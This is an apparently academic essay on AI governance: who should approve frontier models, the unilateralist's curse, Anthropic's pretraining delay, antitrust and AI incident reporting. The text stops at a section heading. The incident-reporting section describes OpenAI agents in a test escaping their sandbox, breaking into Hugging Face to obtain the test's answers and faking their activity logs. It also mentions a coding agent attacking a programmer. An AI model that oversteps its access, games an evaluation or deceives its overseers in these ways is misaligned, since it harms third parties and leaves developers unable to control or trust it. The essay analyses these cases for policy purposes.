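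Officials also make mistakes, both by approving harmful products and by blocking or delaying good ones. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Refusing or delaying a good drug can kill people too, but nobody can identify those victims, so officials may be too cautious. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new US drugs fell by more than half after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Some of that decline had other causes, since drug research also became less productive in Britain.

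Studies of a later change give a better idea of the trade-off between speed and safety. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have safety problems later. Adding staff seems a better way to speed up reviews than pressure to meet deadlines.

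These results don't carry over directly to AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If approving Birch could cause an irreversible disaster, a longer delay would be justified than for a painkiller. The FDA's experience would count against a slow review if Birch were only a slight improvement on Alder.

Licensing could also drive development abroad. That happened to some extent with encryption in the 1990s, when programmers outside the United States wrote software that American companies could not freely export. By moving, a company can escape a development license more easily than a requirement for approval before release, because the license applies where the training happens. A foreign company that wants American customers still needs approval before release, as foreign drug makers do.

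Birch's developer couldn't leave quickly, however, because it would need another site with tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and the US government could block the chips' export. Moving the finished weights would take only hours, so a country that relies on permits should arrange to secure the weights before training starts. To estimate how many companies would leave, economists could track where developers build data centres as the EU enforces its rules and American states tighten theirs.

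## Who should decide

A law that requires permission to train Birch has to name someone who can give it. Whoever decides needs the power to enforce the decision and enough knowledge to decide well. The decision also needs legitimacy, meaning that people subject to it have reason to accept it as binding even when they disagree. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A football fan watching a replay may know better than the referee whether the ball went in, but only the referee's decision counts, and both teams have reason to accept it.

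Being open about a decision doesn't make it legitimate. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) grants that the company wrote it thoughtfully, but objects that no democratic body authorised Anthropic to choose the principles. Public acceptance is better evidence of legitimacy than openness, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes it in its definition of a legitimate process. But people may accept a process only because they don't know how it works.

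In frontier AI, different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*

| Who decides | Power | Knowledge | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full control of their own models, none over rivals' | Know the model best, but know less about attackers | Weak, since nobody elected them and they profit from release |
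| Expert agencies | Strong if a law provides it | Can hire specialists and use secret intelligence, but need access from developers | Comes from the legislature that created them |
| Legislatures | Can bind every company in the country | Broad but shallow, and slow to update | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Courts | Can stop a company once somebody sues | Mostly what the two sides present | Strong on what the law is, weaker on how much risk to take |
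| Citizens' bodies | Usually advisory | Can learn a lot in a few weeks, but rarely see secrets | Good if members are typical of the public and have a clear mandate |
| International institutions | Only what states give them | Can pool expertise, if states share it | Widest reach, though many governments don't represent their people |

Developers have a much better claim to refuse a release than to approve one. If Alder's engineers discover that it can design a virus, they should stop the release even if an agency has already approved it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) concedes that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment, but denies that such a veto entitles the developer to control how customers make ordinary decisions.

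### Experts or voters

The argument for leaving the decision to experts has three premises:

1. Some people can judge much better than others whether a model is dangerous.
2. A wrong judgement could kill a great many people.
3. Whoever is most likely to judge correctly should decide.

The argument concludes that experts should decide whether to allow Birch, but its third premise is weak. The philosopher David Estlund responds to it in *Democratic Authority* (2008) by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

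Someone could also deny that experts are more likely to be right than a large group of ordinary people. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, a large enough majority vote is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is wrong just as often.

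Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this argument for the related question of who should choose an AI system's values. They note that voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, that the theorem can also support deciding by expert panel, and that it only works if there is a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether Alder helps attackers, so a vote among experts makes sense for that question. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to how many patients' lives would justify the risk.

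The democratic argument starts from this second kind of question:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk Birch's benefits are worth, and nobody can prove one side right.
2. A single decision has to apply to all of them.
3. On such a question, nobody's view should count for more because they are richer or better educated.
4. Voting, directly or for representatives, gives each citizen an equal say.

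People who lose the vote therefore have a reason to accept the result, which an expert's certification could not give them. Voters may be badly informed, but a legislature can set the limit on risk and leave an agency to determine whether Birch meets it. A majority might also endanger a minority for its own benefit, so courts have reason to protect some rights regardless of the vote.

The harder problem is that the argument covers only people who can vote, which leaves out Malawians if Congress approves Birch.

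### Should everyone affected have a say?

Political theorists call the remedy the all-affected principle. Applied to Birch, it runs:

1. Anyone whose life a decision puts at serious risk has a claim to influence that decision.
2. Releasing Birch could put people in every country at serious risk.
3. So people in every country have a claim to influence it.

The principle goes too far if it gives people a say in every decision that affects them. Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but they obviously shouldn't get a vote on whom she marries, because it is her life. Limiting the principle to serious risks imposed on others avoids this objection, since the developer has no comparable right to expose strangers to a virus.

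The principle also gives a say to people whom a refusal would harm. A Malawian with a disease that Birch might help cure is affected too, so including Malawi doesn't guarantee a vote against release.

People can have a say without a world election, which nobody could organise for every new model. One option is to consult a random sample of the world's population. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world deliberated about climate change, though it had no authority over governments. Random samples also include few people from small countries. A sample of 1,000 people worldwide, for example, would include only two or three Malawians.

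Consultation between governments is more developed. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously damage a neighbour's environment must notify the neighbour, share an assessment and take its comments into account, but the neighbour cannot veto the project. In 2019, the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules when it chose a site for a nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, but the plant started up the next year.

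Giving every country a veto would go too far the other way. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had just a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a beneficial model, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would block it. A better rule for Birch would require notice, an assessment and a written answer to objections from any country. For irreversible steps, it could also require broad support in every region. Some governments would represent their people poorly, but including them is still closer to the principle than letting one country decide alone.

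### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the common good would release too many dangerous models if each decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and it took only one person who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

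Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would be a mistake, and that *N* developers are each able to release one. If each has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misjudges is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

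A developer that knows this should be more cautious than if it were the only developer. In one version of the model, a lone developer should go ahead whenever it estimates that the net benefit is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when there are four developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above zero by at least the typical size of its errors.

Real developers hire from the same universities and use similar tests, so their mistakes are correlated and they may miss the same dangers. If developers always shared a single judgement, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10%, however many of them there were. If the five shared a judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be 25%. Commercial pressure raises the chance, because it makes every developer more likely to see a profitable model as safe.

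The curse is a reason to give someone else a veto, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes create the reverse problem, since one person's mistake can then block a safe model. The table compares several rules for five developers, on the assumption that everyone, including the regulator, independently misjudges 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets released | Safe model gets blocked |
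|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any developer may release if a regulator agrees | 4% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The regulator here is no wiser than the developers, but it reduces the danger tenfold because a developer and the regulator must both make a mistake before harm occurs. That advantage disappears if the regulator relies on the developers' own tests and makes the same mistakes.

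Majority voting does better still. If dangerous and safe models are equally common, it is the best of these rules unless releasing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. Above that threshold, requiring four votes out of five is better, and requiring unanimity is best only if a dangerous release is more than 729 times as bad.

Developers shouldn't be the voters, because they gain from releases. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. An agency could appoint five assessors from different institutions, have them use different tests and let them vote. A bare majority might be enough to approve a training run that officials can still halt. Publishing weights should need at least four votes, because *The Closing Window* (2026) finds it very likely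 that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on computers nobody monitors.

The strongest evidence against discouraging unilateral action is how much good it has done. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such action is beneficial on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A rule about dangerous models also needn't silence whistleblowers, since warning the public about Birch is very different from releasing it.

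Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often limit the damage. A chemist can safely be optimistic about a new malaria drug because years of testing will follow. But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

### Three decisions about dangerous biology

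In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium until February 1975. That month, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for riskier ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, issued rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

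Bostrom and colleagues use the moratorium as an example of a group avoiding the curse by agreeing to decide together. The scientists had the knowledge, and enough influence over each other to maintain the pause. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet, which also helped. Their claim to legitimacy was weaker. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

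Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments that NIH allowed. Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected, and the city council called for a halt. The city then appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, chaired by the owner of a heating-oil business. Its members spent about 100 hours hearing from scientists on both sides and discussing the evidence. In January 1977, they unanimously recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than NIH required, and the council passed these rules into law a month later. Unlike NIH's rules, the law also covered private companies.

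The halt lasted about seven months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so lay oversight didn't drive the industry away. The board showed that people without scientific training can reach a sensible decision about a technical risk. But it had NIH's rules to build on, and the people most at risk from a leak lived in or near the city whose council made the decision. The people at risk from Birch don't match the population of any city or country nearly as closely.

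The US government took the lead in October 2014. After a series of mishaps at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits, consulted a biosecurity board and held public meetings. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a special review for research that could make a pandemic virus more dangerous.

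Nobody can show whether the pause prevented an accident. Elected leaders were responsible for the decision, which gave it a better democratic basis than Asilomar, but the reviews that followed were largely secret. In early 2019, journalists revealed that officials had cleared two influenza projects without announcing it. The policy didn't settle the matter, and a 2025 executive order paused funding for such research again. The government's power came from its grants, so it could not stop privately funded work or research abroad. This gap would be bigger for AI, because companies fund most frontier development themselves.

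### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic intended to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the security of its model weights and its work on alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no incident prompted the decision, and that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to work that includes alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

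The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect on the race. Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, partly because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two, more than 100 times the median estimate, could greatly reduce the risk.

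Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm that group's forecasts.

But the number of days is a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to do. If the extra work stops someone from stealing the model's weights, it could prevent a disaster without delaying any capability. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is unless the company or its evaluators publish what they fixed.

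The forecast fits the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse. If one of five developers never releases a dangerous model, the chance that any of the five does falls only from 41% to 34%.

Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar also applies here, since Anthropic alone imposed the delay and can end it alone. The public could not have demanded a longer delay or required the same from a rival. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against trusting Amodei with so much power, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei doesn't want to leave the decision to companies either, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls for legislation, including a government power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects officials' judgements to be hard and disputed, but prefers them to trusting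 companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### The lawsuit over slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The companies could relieve that pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal.

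On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

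American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, which will be hard if their main evidence is that several executives praised the same essay. If they prove one, the companies' concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

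Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies needn't wait for one. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration criticised the companies' request, which Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as one for a broad exemption. Such an exemption could protect the leading companies from competition as well as protect the public from AI.

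Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That is a good reason to be wary of a private agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI. Companies' agreements to share test methods or warn each other about security flaws are much easier to defend, because they don't limit what any company sells.

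Asking for a law is a safer way for companies to slow down together. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby jointly even for laws that would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies seeking regulation. A law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement, and voters could remove the people who wrote the law.

The court can't provide that legitimacy. It will decide whether the companies broke the law at their subscribers' expense, but nobody in the case represents people who don't subscribe but would bear the risk of faster development.

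### What political scientists and lawyers could test

Political scientists could measure legitimacy by asking whether people accept decisions they dislike. They could tell respondents in several countries that Birch has been approved or delayed by six months, and randomly vary whether the developer, an agency, a legislature, a citizens' panel or an international body made the decision. The most informative answers would come from people who opposed the decision. Who decided might have only a small effect on their answers. Experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. If the same held for AI, a better procedure would still matter morally but might not prevent resistance.

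Researchers could also estimate how independent AI evaluators are of one another. Five teams could separately assess the same models, some of which the organisers had trained to have dangerous abilities. If the teams kept missing the same abilities, a panel of five would offer little more protection than a single assessor.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend counting how many of a company's decisions changed after someone challenged them. With several years of such records, researchers could test whether giving a safety team a veto changes what a company does. They could also compare Cambridge with towns that left recombinant DNA research to NIH's rules, to see whether lay review delayed research or made accidents less common.

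Lawyers could draft a narrow safety agreement that sets shared tests and security standards but doesn't limit release dates. Companies could then use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask whether it would challenge the agreement. The department promised to answer urgent requests within a week during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a fast reply is possible. Its answer would show how much companies can do together under existing law and which kinds of cooperation need legislation.

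## What counts as an AI emergency

Whoever has the authority to stop a dangerous model also has to know when to stop one. Officials should hear about problems early, but most problems don't justify a shutdown, so the law has to distinguish several kinds of event.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. For example, Alder might recommend a fatal dose of a drug and the patient dies. It is still an incident if a nurse catches the mistake in time, but it is called a near miss. An AI emergency is an incident or threat so severe and urgent that ordinary procedures aren't enough, such as when thieves have Alder's weights and are about to sell them to terrorists. "Crisis" has no settled meaning, but it is a useful word for an emergency that overwhelms the institutions meant to handle it, such as several outbreaks at once that Alder helped cause.

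Definitions of an incident differ mainly in whether they include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, while the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers only events with consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or loss of property. The 2025 paper notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.

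Leaving near misses out of the definition of an AI emergency means losing warnings. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the operators misread what was happening, but the reactor was at low power and nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had never received a clear warning about the first event, made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

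### Missed emergencies and false alarms

If the definition of an emergency is too narrow, officials will miss real ones and the harm will spread, but if it is too broad, they will respond to false alarms, and those responses can also hurt people. In 1976, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis.

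No single definition of an AI emergency can serve for both reporting and shutdown, because the rule for weighing missed dangers against false alarms gives each action a different probability cut-off. Suppose a needless report costs a company $20,000, while failing to report a real danger costs society $100 million on average. The company should then report anything with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being serious. But if a needless shutdown of Alder costs $500 million, and failing to shut it down in a real emergency costs $1 billion, officials should wait until the probability of an emergency is above one in three.

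Because real emergencies are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose companies report 1,000 incidents a year, of which two are real emergencies, and officials use a test that catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The officials will flag about 52 incidents, about 50 of them false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a shutdown. Staff who see 25 false alarms for every real emergency may also stop taking flags seriously.

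### What companies must report

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that any one of these is enough.

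The Act's fixed deadlines, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, apply to "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices. The developer of a model like Alder has a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for those reports.

| Event | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code, most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
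|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | No separate trigger |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate trigger | 5 days | No separate trigger |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury from the same causes |
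| Model deceives its developer | No separate trigger | No separate trigger | 15 days, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Companies that sign the Code also promise updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle to EU rules on data breaches.

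People often describe California's law as covering only disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is more complicated. Those figures define a "catastrophic risk", but developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
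2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

One injury is therefore enough for the first and third kinds, and the fourth requires none. The law still has a serious gap, because if thieves steal Alder's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the first trigger until somebody gets hurt. The law also requires a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already counts as a critical safety incident. The developer could therefore know that terrorists were about to get the weights and have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

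California legislators narrowed the law through late amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

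### Ten incidents and eight criteria

An escalation criterion is a rule that determines which incidents officials must pass to a higher authority or to other states. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws up eight such criteria from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, then applies them to ten incidents.

Assessors first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the rules cover it, since many laws exclude military uses. Three kinds of event then get top priority even if nobody has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. For everything else, assessors ask whether the incident is part of a pattern, what kind of harm it did and how severe it was, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether irreversible damage in one country will affect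 others. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems share.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (international coordination needed) | State-backed hacking with Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (share information or offer help) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
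| Discard (no international response) | An alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues used the exercise to identify four faults in current rules. One is that most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see thieves copy its weights but cannot see what they do with them. Gomez and colleagues write that SB 53 covers weight theft that leads to property damage, but this wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, and the reporting duty is narrower.

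Another fault is that the rules consider incidents one at a time. Grok produced up to about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. No single image would count as a major incident, but together they did enormous harm. EU financial regulation handles this better by making banks assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

Some legal thresholds are also impossible to apply in practice. An engineer looking at server logs can't tell whether Alder has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The EU's financial rules instead use quantities a company can measure, such as whether a failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours.

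The last fault concerns ongoing harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that counts this as an incident would be triggered every week, but a rule that excludes it wouldn't be triggered even if the problem got worse. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies agree on categories, track how common each problem is and report unusual changes. I think this is the paper's best idea, although a rate alone can't show that a chatbot is responsible, because some people in any group that large will have psychosis or mania anyway.

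The test is much weaker evidence than the diagnosis. It was a walkthrough, in which people read about an incident and reason through what a rule would have done. The people who wrote the criteria also chose and judged the incidents. On the paper's own scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the severity needed for escalation in any single category, and the framework has no way to add harms across categories. The assessors escalated both anyway after considering the incidents as a group, but other assessors might have discarded them.

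Ten prominent incidents also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. To find out, researchers could give independent assessors several hundred ordinary incidents mixed with a few serious ones, reveal only what officials would have known on each day, and count the false alarms and missed emergencies.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents escaped the isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it found no sign of tampering with its public models.

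Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI staff found evidence in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 July, roughly ten days after the agents' reported escape, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. It also notified EU authorities and said it had been in contact with law enforcement.

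Jonathan Snow of the California governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the three triggers that require harm, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

It is harder to say whether the incident met the deception trigger. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) said that the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much stronger evidence of deception. The statute excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although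 KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that it does.

The remaining question is whether the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. A company must answer this question to know whether it has to send the state a short notice, even though the notice is meant to help officials answer such questions.

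The breach fits more easily into the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which doesn't require an injury. But the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its powers to demand information or order a recall began on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The incident was probably not an emergency, because Hugging Face's own security team stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. But nobody could have been sure of that while the agents were still at large, and under Gomez and colleagues' criteria the loss of control alone would have been enough to escalate the case to the highest level. Officials needed a prompt report far more than they needed emergency powers. The reporting deadlines wouldn't have guaranteed one, since they start only when a company discovers its model's involvement.

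*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that current rules don't reliably get such incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety elsewhere. It recommends that companies report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Companies would also have to preserve data, make it easier to trace agents to their operators, and show that they had fixed what went wrong. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July breach, but they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, which was one of the most important questions.

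A duty to report near misses could discourage companies from looking for them. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and honestly. In a similar arrangement for aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Anonymity would protect AI companies less, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which one had filed a report. A scheme for AI would therefore have to rely more on waiving penalties.

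### Who may declare an emergency, and what they may order

If a report reveals an emergency, officials might want to issue three kinds of order. They could require a developer to hand over information, which imposes little burden and does no lasting damage if the alarm is false. They could require the developer to shut down a model, which also stops its legitimate uses. Or they could require data centres to stop supplying computing power, which might stop stolen copies of the model but could also cut off innocent customers, including hospitals. It makes sense to let a single agency demand information immediately, and to require more evidence and more senior approval for the other two orders.

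No American statute clearly lets a federal official shut down an AI model because it is dangerous, so a president would have to use laws written for other purposes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone can declare an emergency, which unlocks special powers in more than 100 other statutes. The statute presidents use most covers threats that come largely from abroad. It might help if foreign thieves were selling Alder's weights, but it would help much less if Alder were out of control in a Texas data centre. A 1934 law lets the president close wire communications, but only during a war or the threat of one. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers share safety information. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

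A president can't simply assume emergency powers either. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines published that September apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. For Alder, that would mean agreeing in advance on who to call, monitoring how people used it, restricting access during an attack and investigating afterwards.

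On paper, China is better prepared for an AI emergency than the United States, because it has already assigned many of the jobs. But the AI guidelines aren't binding, and Zhang and colleagues note that existing Chinese measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Strong powers also don't help if people are afraid to report bad news. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. The United States has weaker powers over AI but more independent courts and journalists, who can uncover what officials or companies want to hide.

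### Responding to loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches responses to the kind of incident. It covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the Hugging Face breach would not qualify. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so all governments can do is strengthen infrastructure in advance to make such a situation less likely.

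For the other cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, automated systems might interact too fast for anyone to supervise, and disconnecting them from each other ends the problem. These cases call for automatic circuit breakers, like the rule that pauses US share trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7%. In an adversarial case, the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it, so officials need a planned series of escalating measures and must remove the threat before lifting any of them. For both kinds, responses fall into three classes of severity, from action at one facility to measures affecting whole countries.

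Circuit breakers look like the better investment for now, because a brief, automatic pause does little harm if it is unnecessary. The most severe measures could themselves be disasters, so officials would need to be nearly certain before using them. But the framework leaves out detection and verification, the steps where OpenAI was slow in July. It may also be hard at first to tell an accident from an attack. As far as anyone knows, the OpenAI agents weren't trying to harm the company, but they did get around its controls.

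### Making emergency powers end

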